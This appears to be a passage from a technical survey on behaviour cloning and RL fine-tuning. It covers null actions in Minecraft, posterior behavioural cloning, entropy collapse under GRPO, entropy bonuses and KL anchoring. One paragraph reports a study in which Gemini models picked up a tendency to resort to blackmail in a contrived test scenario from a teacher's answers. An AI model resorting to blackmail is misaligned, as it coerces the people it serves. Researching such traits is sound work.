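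The remedy is less dependable than that result suggests. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026), policies trained to predict past actions did not always improve with a longer history. Part of the earlier gain seems to come from freezing the image encoder, which the original work had treated as a way to save computation. *BPP* (2026) notes that adding past observations still often hurts robot imitation, and gives the policy only a few important past moments, chosen by a vision-language model.

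Robots that follow spoken or written instructions can learn another shortcut. If every kitchen scene in the training data is paired with one task, a policy can recognise the kitchen and ignore the instruction. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) concludes that more data helps only when it adds the relevant variation, such as the same kitchen with different tasks. This fits the driving results, where training on more of the same traffic made the cars stop more.

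In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) train a small network to correct a large robot model whose weights stay fixed. When a human operator takes over, the small network learns the difference between the operator's action and the large model's action. If it receives the large model's action as an input, it can subtract that action, and it then has to learn the operator's whole behaviour from scratch. Guo and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to ordinary behaviour cloning for any dataset, so more data does not help. They therefore withhold that input. On a real socket-insertion task, two hours of human corrections then raised success from 10.0% to 53.3%.

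They call the wider family of shortcuts "a standing hazard of imitation learning". They also cite a study that rejects causal confusion as the explanation and attributes the problem to feedback, in which the policy's own actions lead it to situations missing from the demonstrations. The two accounts overlap, since a stopped car keeps producing the low speed that the policy uses as a cue to stay stopped.

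### How doing nothing took over in Minecraft

The agent that Baker and colleagues trained on Minecraft videos had a similar problem. It acted 20 times per second, and 35% of human players' actions were null actions, in which they pressed no key and left the mouse still. They might be waiting for something in the game, pausing between actions or fetching a glass of water. Early versions of the cloned agent chose the null action far more often, in many cases more than 95% of the time.

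A likely explanation is that one null action makes another more likely. After a null action the screen looks much the same, and in the human data a player who has been still for a while usually stays still a little longer. Suppose human pauses average 10 frames and the active stretches between them average 18.6, so that null actions make up 35% of frames. If the clone's pauses grow to about 350 frames while its active stretches stay the same length, that share reaches 95%, even though the clone is no more likely to start a pause.

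The researchers compared keeping every null action, removing all of them, removing only runs of at least 3, and removing only runs of at least 21. Filtering generally helped, and it raised the rate at which the agent crafted every item they tracked. Removing runs of 3 or more worked slightly better than the other filters, but they discovered this after they had trained their largest models with every null action removed, so their reinforcement learning started from models trained on data without null actions.

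*Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (2020), an earlier entry in a Minecraft competition, also discarded all samples in which the player did nothing. *CrafterDojo* (2025) was more selective in Crafter, a similar but simpler game. It removed pauses shorter than 20 steps and everything during sleep, but kept longer waits, which can be useful. In one recording, the agent stands behind a stone to avoid a skeleton's arrows. The filtering cut the share of null actions from about 50% to 3% and raised the agent's score from 95.48 to 97.68.

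The best Minecraft filter kept short pauses and removed long ones, while the Crafter filter did the reverse. A good filter therefore depends on why the demonstrators paused, which is not clear from how often they paused.

### Actions that the clone never learned

Cloning can also lose an action altogether. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) begins with the tabular case. If the demonstrator took action $a$ in $T(s,a)$ of the $T(s)$ recorded visits to state $s$, behaviour cloning gives that action the probability $T(s,a)/T(s)$, which is zero if the data contain no example of it in that state.

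If the demonstrators turn right 10% of the time in a given state and the data contain ten visits to it, there is a 35% chance that none of those visits includes a right turn. In that case, the clone gives right turns a probability of zero, or close to zero if it uses a softmax.

Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that this can block later learning. They construct environments in which, with fewer than $1/(20\epsilon)$ demonstrations, at least half of all possible datasets produce a clone that lacks a necessary action. No policy restricted to the clone's actions can then come within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's return. Training on the clone's own attempts doesn't help, because they never include the missing action.

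Taking occasional random actions would let the policy try missing actions, but it would also disrupt states where the clone already acts correctly. If an episode has 100 steps and one random action ruins it, a 1% chance of a random action at each step ruins 63% of episodes. Ruining only 1% of episodes requires a rate of about 0.01%. With ten possible actions, the policy would then try a particular missing action about once in 100,000 visits to the state.

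The formal version uses a measure of coverage, $\gamma$. A policy has coverage $\gamma$ if it gives every action at least $\gamma$ times the demonstrator's probability, so that finding an action takes at most about $1/\gamma$ times as many samples as it would from the demonstrator. For $A$ actions, $S$ states, episodes of $H$ steps and $T$ demonstrations, uniform noise that preserves the clone's performance guarantee can in the worst case achieve only

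$$\gamma \lesssim \frac{1}{A}\cdot\frac{H^2 S\log T}{T}$$

This limit shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, because a better clone has more to lose from random actions.

Their alternative adds randomness only where the data leave doubt about what the demonstrator would do. It starts by assuming that every possible demonstrator policy is equally likely, updates this on the data and averages over the policies that remain plausible. In the tabular case, the result is

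$$\pi_{post}(a \mid s) = \frac{T(s,a)+1}{T(s)+A}$$

which amounts to adding one imaginary observation of every action. For three actions, one of which never appears in the data, this gives:

| Visits | Counts | Plain cloning | Posterior policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6, 4, 0 | 0.600, 0.400, 0 | 0.538, 0.385, 0.077 |
| 1,000 | 600, 400, 0 | 0.600, 0.400, 0 | 0.599, 0.400, 0.001 |

The unseen action keeps a probability of 7.7% after ten visits, since the demonstrator may well use it, but almost none after a thousand. Mixing a small share of this policy into the clone preserves the clone's performance guarantee and gives rare actions a coverage of about $1/(A+H)$. Wagenmaker and colleagues also show that no method with the same guarantee can do much better than $1/A$.

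Robots have continuous actions and seldom see the same state twice, so counting is impossible. Instead, the researchers train an ensemble of networks on resampled copies of the demonstrations. Disagreement between the networks indicates that the data are sparse. The researchers then add noise to each demonstrated action according to that disagreement and train a single diffusion policy on the result.

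On 16 tasks from Libero, a simulated robot benchmark, the new policy and the plain clone began with similar success rates, 23.5% and 22.2%. The team then collected 2,000 attempts, trained a network to estimate the value of each action, and had the robot sample several actions and take the highest-rated one. This raised success to 63.4% with the new policy and 36.3% with the plain clone. A clone trained with the same amount of noise in every state reached 47.6%, so uniform noise helped here despite its poor worst case. On a real robot arm with ten demonstrations of putting corn in a pot, the new policy improved from 7 successes in 20 to 13, and the plain clone from 3 to 5.

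Sampling several actions and choosing one doesn't change the policy's weights, so those results provide little direct evidence about PPO. The closest evidence comes from DPPO, a policy-gradient method that adapts PPO to diffusion policies. On Square, the hardest of three simulated manipulation tasks, the new starting policy needed about half as many samples to reach 75% success.

Another test, on Lift, the simplest of those tasks, separated the policy that gathers experience from the policy that acts at the end. Plain cloning in both roles gave 68.1% success. Using the wider policy only at the end gave 82.7%, while using it only to gather experience gave 29.4%. The wider policy therefore helped by offering more actions to choose from, and the experience it collected was no better. PPO uses one policy for both, so the distinction is hard to apply to it, but the useful action still has to be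 available.

### When more imitation makes reinforcement learning worse

Too much imitation training can harm a language model even when the training data stay the same. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Siddharth Aphale and Kelly Liu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small programming model, on 5,000 problems with worked solutions from Gemini 2.5 Flash. They saved checkpoints at between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs (passes through the data). They then trained each checkpoint for 400 steps with GRPO, using eight answers per group, no KL penalty and the looser upper clipping limit from *DAPO*. The reward was positive if a program passed all its unit tests and zero otherwise. They repeated everything with three random seeds.

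They tested the models on 40 programming problems and reported pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Entropy here means the randomness of an answer's first token, a narrower measure than policy entropy over the whole answer.

| SFT epochs | Entropy before GRPO (nats) | pass@1 before GRPO | Highest pass@10 during GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
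| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

The ranking reversed under GRPO, so a developer who picked the checkpoint with the best pass@1, as is common, would have picked the one that did worst. Aphale and Liu cite a larger study by Kang and colleagues, covering hundreds of models, in which more than two epochs of supervised fine-tuning also harmed GRPO results.

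GRPO widened the relative difference in entropy between the checkpoints. The researchers tracked the lowest first-token entropy among five test problems, which they call worst-token entropy. From step 10 to step 400, it fell from 0.078 to 0.049 nats for the 1.0-epoch model and from 0.018 to 0.004 nats for the 5.8-epoch model. The ratio between the two models grew from 4.3 to 12.3.

Supervised fine-tuning hardly changed the range of problems that the models could solve. Before GRPO, all five checkpoints produced at least one correct program in 64 attempts (pass@64) for between 89.7% and 93.2% of problems. Longer imitation did change how the model spread probability over its answers.

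Aphale and Liu explain the failure as a cycle with five stages:

1. Long supervised fine-tuning lowers the policy's entropy.
2. The eight answers to a prompt become nearly identical, and pass@1 falls. In one run of the 5.8-epoch model, it was 8.5% at step 50 and 2.0% at step 200.
3. The rewards within a group stop varying.
4. Without differences in reward, most groups give no gradient.
5. The policy stops improving, while leftover optimizer momentum and weight decay continue to erode its abilities.

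The third stage has an exact formula. Let each of $g$ answers be correct with probability $p$, and let $\bar r$ be the fraction of the group that is correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The variance of the rewards in the group is $\bar r(1-\bar r)$. Since the average of $\bar r$ is $p$ and its variance is $p(1-p)/g$, the expected variance of the rewards is

$$p - p^2 - \frac{p(1-p)}{g} = p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

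With groups of eight, the expected variance of rewards within a group is 0.133 when pass@1 is 18.7% and 0.017 when it is 2.0%. Over the same drop, the chance that all eight rewards are the same rises from 19% to 85%. This chance is $(1-p)^8 + p^8$, where $p$ is pass@1, and it exceeds one half when $p$ falls below 8.3%. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so the few groups with mixed results still produce advantages of normal size. The share of groups with identical rewards, which produce no advantages, is therefore more informative than the variance.

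This calculation explains why a policy has trouble recovering once its accuracy is low, but not why the accuracy fell. Making the answers more alike does not in itself lower the average success rate, because a model that always repeats one answer can be right every time. Pass@1 dropped from 18.7% to 8.5% in the first 50 steps, when most groups should still have had mixed rewards. One possible cause is the penalties described in the previous section, which can move probability from one wrong answer to another.

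The same recipe did not harm DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Its pass@1 before GRPO was between 35% and 41%, far above the threshold, and GRPO improved every checkpoint slightly without changing their ranking. After 5.8 epochs its entropy was 0.185 nats, lower than the best Qwen checkpoint's, so low entropy alone was not enough to cause the failure. However, the two models differ in many ways besides their success rates.

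The size of the reversal is also uncertain. In a second evaluation, with 128 samples per problem instead of 20, pass@10 after GRPO was 59.7% for the 1.0-epoch model and 55.3% for the 5.8-epoch model. That gap is 4.4 percentage points, compared with 32.5 between the highest scores during training. All five Qwen checkpoints scored 1.7 to 14.8 points lower after GRPO than before it in this evaluation, and the 5.8-epoch model lost the most. Longer supervised fine-tuning still looks harmful, but perhaps much less so than the table suggests.

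Neither of two attempted repairs worked. A KL penalty lowered the highest pass@10 of both the 1.0-epoch and the 5.8-epoch model, though the pair tried only one strength and one seed. For the 5.8-epoch model, they also tried label smoothing, which trains the network to leave some probability on every token in the vocabulary. This raised pass@1 to 60%, but pass@10 under GRPO never exceeded 21.4%. The 60% success rate is well above the 8.3% threshold, so the formula cannot explain this failure either. Label smoothing resembles the uniform noise that Wagenmaker and colleagues warn about, because it adds randomness regardless of which alternatives are plausible.

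### Does cleaning the demonstrations work?

Removing null actions helped in Minecraft and Crafter, where software can identify every one of them. Cleaning the data can also work for shortcuts that are harder to see. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that takes a book from a shelf by pulling it out horizontally or, if another book lies on top, vertically. Both motions were equally common in the demonstrations, but most horizontal pulls happened in front of a white background. In tests with a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally when it should have pulled vertically, and it succeeded only 44% of the time. A method called Cupid identified the demonstrations that contributed most to the failures, and rebalancing the data accordingly raised success to 84%.

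Traits of language models have proved harder to remove. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* had already reported that most of the safety-related traits it examined in Gemini came from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The paper does not extend this finding to other model families. If the finding holds, such traits are part of the prior that reinforcement learning starts from, and filtering the fine-tuning data would be a natural way to remove them.

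Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026) investigates why filtering fine-tuning data for safety properties often fails. It examines three traits of Gemini 3 Flash: expressing negative emotion when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The researchers fine-tuned the model's pretrained checkpoint on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3, an open model, with answers from different teacher models.

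The blackmail and the doubts about the date persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not when the answers came from the original Olmo data, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1. The prompts were identical, so these two traits must have come from the answers. Negative emotion depended more on the choice of prompts.

The team then looked for the answers responsible. One or both teachers mentioned a date on 734 of the prompts. Replacing only Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's eliminated the date confusion, but deleting the prompts and keeping the rest of Gemini's answers hardly changed it. For blackmail, the same was true of 540 prompts on which a teacher had played a role. Gemini's answers to 89 prompts involving refusals, less than 1% of the data, were also enough to increase blackmail.

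Subliminal learning seems unlikely to explain this result, because it requires the teacher and student to start from the same initial weights, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not. In that effect, which Anthropic described in 2025, a student model can acquire a teacher's trait from unrelated data, such as lists of numbers, even after a filter has removed every explicit reference to the trait. Google DeepMind leaves open two other explanations. The answers that remain after filtering may contain mild versions of the trait that filters miss, or they may fit a general character from which the model infers the rest. The results are preliminary.

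Both explanations depend on how a network generalises. Deleting an example removes one reason to behave in a certain way but provides no example of behaving differently, so the network generalises from the remaining data. Something similar happened in Minecraft with a version of the agent that treated each key as a separate decision. It often chose the null action even though Baker and colleagues had removed every null action from its training data. If players in some state press forward and attack half the time, and left and drop the other half, such a policy gives each of the four keys a 50% chance and presses none of them 6% of the time. A policy that chose among whole combinations of keys chose the null action far less often.

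Replacing the unwanted answers gives the network something else to copy, but it requires a teacher without the trait. The researchers suggest that developers could first produce such a teacher, for instance by reinforcement learning, and then train later models on its answers.

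## Atari agents fine-tuned with different entropy bonuses

A developer who cannot clean the demonstrations can still add an entropy bonus to PPO, so that the policy keeps trying actions that the demonstrator seldom took. In 2025 three Stanford students, Orney, Mlauzi and Birikorang, tested this on four Atari games for a course project. They trained an expert agent for one million steps, cloned it from 500 episodes of play, and fine-tuned the clone with PPO for another million steps. They compared entropy coefficients of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.9.

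Without an entropy bonus, the policy sharpened around the actions that the clone already preferred. Adding a bonus flattened the action probabilities towards uniform but didn't change which actions were most likely. In the harder games, the agents trained with a bonus also lost skill they had learned by imitation.

This is a small student project, and a million steps is a short run for Atari. The sharpening fits the mechanism derived above, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning amplified a bad habit, because the demonstrator was a trained expert and the clone's most probable actions may often have been the right ones. The results with a bonus are more puzzling, since a bonus is supposed to help a policy find new behaviour.

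### The policy that an entropy bonus aims for

In a single state, PPO with an entropy coefficient $\alpha$ tries to maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) + \alpha H(\pi)$$

Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to 1, gives $r(a) - \alpha(\log\pi(a) + 1) = \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the same for every action. Solving for the policy gives

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\exp(r(a)/\alpha)}{\sum_b \exp(r(b)/\alpha)}$$

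The cloned policy does not appear in this formula. Two clones with opposite habits have the same optimum, and nothing in it protects a useful skill from the demonstrations. (KL anchoring, by contrast, keeps the cloned policy in the objective.)

For the three-action example, with rewards of 0.5 for S, 1 for G and 0 for O, the optimum depends heavily on the coefficient:

| Coefficient | S | G | O | Average reward |
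|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.117 | 0.867 | 0.016 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.302 | 0.526 | 0.173 | 0.68 |

G is the most likely action in every row, although the clone chose it only 10% of the time.

The bonus also helps from the first update. It adds $-\alpha\pi_a(\log\pi_a + H)$ to the push on each logit. With a coefficient of 0.25 and a step size of 1, the push on S falls from 0.060 to 0.002 and the push on G rises from 0.060 to 0.095. This term doesn't require the policy to sample G, because the network computes every action's probability in each state the agent visits.

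But training may still not reach that point, because the update toward G shrinks as G becomes rarer. In the earlier case where only S and G remain and G starts at a probability of 0.001, a coefficient of 0.01 reduces the number of steps G needs to reach a probability of one half from about 1,000 to about 900, and a coefficient of 0.25 reduces it to about 260. A bonus is therefore better at preserving an action than at recovering one that the clone has almost lost, and it has no effect in states that the policy never reaches.

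### Why the peaks stayed in place

An entropy bonus can flatten a policy but cannot, by itself, change which action is most likely. If two actions in a state have equal probabilities, the bonus pushes their logits equally, so with small steps neither can overtake the other. For instance, taking the square root of each probability in the example and rescaling changes 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30 to 0.47, 0.19 and 0.33, which flattens the policy but keeps the order. In a deep network, updates from other states can disturb the order, but the bonus still provides no information about which action is better, so putting G ahead of S depends on the reward.

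If the bonus is large enough to outweigh the reward, the policy should become flatter but still peak at the actions the clone favored, which is what the students observed. They would have seen the same pattern whether or not better actions existed.

The students' entropy coefficients of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.9 were 5, 50 and 90 times the 0.01 that Schulman and colleagues used for Atari. Even 0.9 looks tolerable in the three-action example, because G is worth twice as much as S. But an Atari agent acts many times a second and can often correct a wrong move in the next frame, so the best action may be only slightly better than the rest.

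In a game with many steps, the reward in the formula becomes the action's average return. Suppose there are 18 actions, and the best has a return 0.1 higher than each of the other 17:

| Coefficient | Probability of the best action |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.999 |
| 0.05 | 0.303 |
| 0.5 | 0.067 |
| 0.9 | 0.062 |
| Uniform policy | 0.056 |

With an entropy bonus of 0.5 or 0.9, even the policy that is optimal for the training objective plays barely better than random. It is therefore unsurprising that agents lose the skill they learned by cloning, particularly in games that penalize mistakes.

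The numbers would change with the size of the rewards, because the balance between bonus and reward depends on the coefficient, the reward scale and the initial policy (*Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*, 2026). Many PPO implementations also divide the advantages in each batch by their standard deviation. In the three-action example, that standard deviation is 0.3 at the start, so a coefficient of 0.25 has the effect that 0.075 would have without the division. Once S reaches 98% and the other actions have 1% each, the standard deviation is 0.07 and the same coefficient has the effect of 0.018. The bonus therefore weakens relative to the reward as the policy concentrates on one action. This effect is smaller with many states, since advantages in other states keep the standard deviation higher.

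The students' results are good evidence that a large entropy bonus can erase skill learned by imitation. It is hard to tell from them whether a modest bonus helps, because the experiment tested no coefficient between 0 and 0.05, where the usual Atari setting falls.

### Smaller bonuses in games

Serfilippi, Franceschelli and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity-Regularized Proximal Policy Optimization*, tested much of that range, though with agents trained from scratch. They ran PPO with no bonus and with five coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1, using five random seeds for each. On the Atari games Asteroids and Riverraid, PPO without a bonus did poorly. A well-chosen coefficient improved the score, while a lower one had little effect and a higher one hurt performance.

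In CoinRun, a platform game, raising the entropy coefficient severely reduced performance. Serfilippi and colleagues suggest that only a few of its 15 actions are useful, so the bonus mostly makes the agent waste moves. High coefficients also stalled learning in Crafter. On two simpler tasks, balancing a pole and driving a car around a track, the bonus made little difference to the final score.

The researchers also built a task of adjustable difficulty, in which an agent balances poles on several carts linked by springs and dampers. With up to eight carts, PPO could solve the task without an entropy bonus. With ten or eleven, it needed a well-tuned one. With nine, a coefficient that was too high, though no higher than 0.1, could make an agent unlearn a good strategy. This resembles the students' loss of cloned skill.

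The right size for the entropy bonus varies between games. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), agents learned a four-player card game by playing against themselves. PPO without a bonus often gave its top action a probability above 90%, even at ambiguous points such as the first trick. The best coefficient tested was 0.05, the same as the students' smallest bonus. Unlike many Atari games, a card game also gives an agent a reason to stay unpredictable.

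Some strong agents still use a plain entropy bonus. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent trained with PPO to play an online strategy game, with an entropy bonus to stop it settling too early on narrow strategies. Pulling the policy towards several hand-written heuristics instead of using the bonus brought no improvement.

### Attempts to improve on the bonus

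To make the coefficient less critical, Serfilippi and colleagues replaced entropy with a measure that they call complexity. It multiplies the entropy by the squared distance from a uniform policy:

$$C(\pi) = H(\pi)\sum_a\left(\pi(a)-\frac{1}{|A|}\right)^2$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. Complexity is zero for a uniform policy and for a deterministic one, so maximising it pushes the policy away from both. Across their games it worked over a wider range of coefficients than the entropy bonus did, and it did little damage where no bonus was needed.

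But the same property could strengthen a cloned policy's habit. With three actions, complexity is highest when one action has a probability of about 0.83 and the other two split the rest equally. S starts at 0.60 in the three-action example, so the complexity bonus raises S and lowers both G and O. An entropy bonus does the opposite. The complexity bonus would lower S only near the end of a collapse. The experiments included no cloned policies, so they could not have revealed this problem.

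Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026) store an agent's best episodes, give extra reward for behaviour that resembles them and add a behaviour-cloning loss on the stored episodes. This made PPO learn substantially faster across 49 Atari games, with ten million steps per game. Storing episodes could keep the policy from losing G after a lucky success, since it would no longer depend on sampling G again soon. But until G has succeeded once, the best stored episodes may all contain the shortcut.

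A further alternative is to make entropy part of the return. The usual PPO bonus rewards randomness in the states that the policy happened to visit. *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017) instead uses a return in which each step contributes

$$r(s,a) - \tau\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

where $\tau$ plays the same role as $\alpha$. An action then also gets credit for leading to states where the policy will be random later. This may keep more routes open in a long task, but the extra randomness can also be worthless. An agent can earn it in a room where no action matters.

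### Why earlier studies found little benefit

The largest early test of PPO's design choices gave little support to entropy bonuses. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. They tried entropy bonuses, minimum levels of entropy and several KL penalties. None of these helped significantly on four of the robots. On the fifth, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, constraints helped, especially the one on entropy. The exact minimum hardly mattered, so Andrychowicz and colleagues attribute the gain to the strong penalty at the start of training.

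They offer two possible reasons for the weak results. PPO's clipping already limits changes to the policy, which could make KL penalties redundant, and a carefully chosen initial policy may explore enough without an entropy bonus. The initial policy mattered in their experiments. On Humanoid, starting the last layer with smaller weights raised performance by 66%, because the robot then began with almost the same distribution of actions in every state.

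A cloned policy starts with action probabilities that vary between states and can be close to zero for actions that the demonstrator rarely took, so the second explanation doesn't apply to it. Andrychowicz and colleagues also averaged performance over all of training, which lasted one or two million steps, so their scoring favoured agents that learned quickly. A bonus that slowed learning at first could have scored badly even if it prevented a collapse later.

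An entropy bonus can also help for reasons unrelated to sampling rare actions. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) found that policy optimisation can be difficult even with exact gradients, because of the shape of the objective. In some environments, a more random policy made that objective smoother. So if reward improves with a bonus, the agent has not necessarily discovered a neglected action.

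### Cloned policies in a grid world

In *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025) cloned policies from expert demonstrations in BabyAI and MiniGrid, where an agent moves through rooms on a grid to reach or collect objects. They fine-tuned each policy on 50 fixed layouts, using three random seeds, then tested it from the original starting positions and from new ones, often in different rooms.

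| Task | Cloned, original start | After PPO, original start | Cloned, new start | After PPO, new start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goto | 34.2% | 46.2% | 30.2% | 21.1% |
| Pickup | 21.4% | 33.4% | 15.2% | 12.5% |
| Synthseq | 20.2% | 32.2% | 20.0% | 16.6% |
| Bosslevel | 20.6% | 38.8% | 23.8% | 26.6% |
| Four Rooms | 70.4% | 89.2% | 65.0% | 15.3% |

PPO improved success from the original positions on every task, but from new positions it made the policy worse on four of the five, with an especially large drop on Four Rooms. On the BabyAI tasks, the cloned policy also solved more layouts than the policy trained with PPO when given many attempts at each one. All of these layouts were used in fine-tuning, so PPO had lost solutions to problems it was still training on.

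Hamid and colleagues argue that entropy bonuses do little about this because they vary single actions rather than whole strategies. An agent can choose randomly between left and right at every step and still leave through the same door. The argument is plausible, but they tested PPO with a bonus for actions the agent had seldom tried in a given state, not with an entropy bonus. The bonus they tested lowered PPO's success from the original positions on four of the five tasks.

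Hamid and colleagues' own method scores four attempts together, multiplying their average return by the fraction of attempts that visit different sets of rooms. Four successes along the same route score zero. Every attempt in the group gets the same advantage, so a failed attempt can become more likely if it adds variety to a group with successes. This version of PPO beat the standard one on all five tasks, from both the original and the new positions. On Goto, success from the original positions reached 80.2%, against 46.2% for standard PPO. The method needs a simulator that can return to earlier states, and someone has to decide what counts as a different strategy. The set of rooms visited is a natural measure in a grid world, but Hamid and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable measure is harder to design for continuous control.

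## Holding the policy near its demonstrations: Minecraft, NetHack and robots

KL anchoring, unlike an entropy bonus, favours what the cloned policy already does. It penalises departures from useful skills and bad habits alike, so it tends to preserve both.

### What an anchored policy converges to

In a single state, training with KL anchoring maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \beta\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

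where $\pi_0$ is the cloned policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the anchor. The same derivation as for the entropy bonus now gives $r(a) - \beta(\log\pi(a) - \log\pi_0(a) + 1) = \lambda$ for every action, and hence

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\exp(r(a)/\beta)}{\sum_b \pi_0(b)\exp(r(b)/\beta)}$$

Each action starts from its prior probability and gains a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. For the three-action example, with priors of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 and rewards of 0.5, 1 and 0, the optimum is:

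| β | S | G | O | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.039 | 0.961 | under 0.001 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 0.435 | 0.536 | 0.029 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.611 | 0.277 | 0.112 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.634 | 0.174 | 0.192 | 0.49 |

G is more likely than S only if $\beta$ is below $0.5/\ln 6$, or about 0.28. A policy that always chooses S has a divergence of $\ln(1/0.6) = 0.51$ nats from the clone, and one that always chooses G has a divergence of $\ln(1/0.1) = 2.30$ nats. Switching from S to G therefore adds 0.5 to the reward and $1.79\beta$ to the penalty. Among deterministic policies, the one that always chooses the clone's most likely action has the smallest penalty.

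A strong anchor, with $\beta$ above $0.5/\ln 3$ (about 0.46), leaves the shortcut more common than it was in the clone, because only part of the probability that O loses goes to G and the rest goes to S. An entropy bonus does not have this effect. With a coefficient of 0.25, S ends at 12% under the entropy bonus and at 43% under the anchor.

If G is rarer in the clone, the anchor has to be weaker, but not by much. With S still at 60%, G becomes more likely than S when $\beta$ is below 0.12 if G's prior is 1%, and below 0.08 if its prior is 0.1%. If the clone gives G a probability of zero, no value of $\beta$ helps.

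*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches the same formula by splitting the penalty into an entropy bonus and a term that rewards actions the reference policy considers likely. If the reference policy is uniform, the second term is constant, so anchoring becomes an ordinary entropy bonus. According to the paper, an anchored policy cannot collapse, because its optimum gives every action a positive probability whenever the reference does. This guarantee is weak in practice. At a $\beta$ of 0.05, O keeps a probability of about six in a billion, and a useful action with that probability would almost never be sampled either.

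The anchor slows a collapse that is under way, but it has no effect at the first update, because the policy still equals the clone. Suppose S has since reached 98% and the other two actions have 1% each. An anchor with a $\beta$ of 0.25 raises the push on G's logit from 0.005 to 0.012, without the policy having to sample G. It also changes the push on O from −0.005 to +0.005, although O earns no reward.

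### Two directions for the penalty

The penalty above is the *reverse* KL divergence, $D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, which averages over the new policy's actions. Some developers use the *forward* divergence, $D_{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, which averages over the clone's actions. Apart from a constant, the forward divergence equals the behaviour cloning loss with the clone as demonstrator.

The two penalties differ most when the policy stops taking an action. If the policy never takes O, the forward penalty becomes infinite, because the clone takes O 30% of the time. The reverse penalty stays finite unless the policy takes an action that the clone never takes.

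The forward penalty also has a different optimum:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_0(a)}{\lambda - r(a)}$$

where $\lambda$ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a $\beta$ of 0.25, the example ends with S at 0.279, G at 0.649 and O at 0.072. Compared with the reverse penalty, this keeps more of the worthless action and less of the shortcut, and G beats S at any $\beta$ below 0.44. A strong forward anchor still favours the clone's habit, and above a $\beta$ of 1 it too leaves S more common than in the clone.

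*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that research on language models has concentrated on the reverse KL divergence and largely overlooked other divergences as a way to preserve diversity. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that switching from reverse to forward KL may not be enough by itself. With either one, the optimal policy often concentrates on a single kind of answer, so even a perfect training algorithm would lose diversity.

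Under the reverse KL penalty, the ratio between two answers' probabilities is their prior ratio multiplied by $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. With a $\beta$ of 0.001, which is in the range that language-model developers use, a reward difference of only 0.01 multiplies the prior ratio by about 22,000.

Rewards are often equal when an automatic check marks answers as right or wrong. If S and G both earned 1, S would stay six times as likely as G at every value of $\beta$, so weakening the anchor would not change that ratio. As O disappeared, S would approach 86% and G 14%. The forward formula gives the same ratio, since $\lambda - r(a)$ is equal for both. A forward penalty can therefore stop a correct but unusual answer from vanishing, but it doesn't make that answer as likely as the clone's favourite.

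GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of good answers that the reference policy considers unlikely. If S and G were equally good, adding $\beta\ln 6$ to the reward for G would make them equally probable. In tests on language models and a model that designs molecules, the adjustment increased diversity without lowering quality. However, it can only reward answers that the policy samples, so it doesn't solve the problem of finding G.

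*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty counteracts but does not change. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that the final probabilities are proportional to the rewards and do not depend on the prior. In the three-action example, G would end at two thirds and S at one third, so the policy would still take an action known to be inferior a third of the time.

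### A fading anchor in Minecraft

Baker and colleagues used a forward KL penalty to fine-tune the Minecraft agent they had cloned from videos, whose frequent null actions had caused trouble earlier. The goal was to craft a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting in a new world. Proficient players usually need more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions. The agent earned a reward for each item on the way, from logs and planks to iron tools and diamonds, with larger rewards for later items. They trained it with phasic policy gradient, a variant of PPO that adds separate phases for training the value function.

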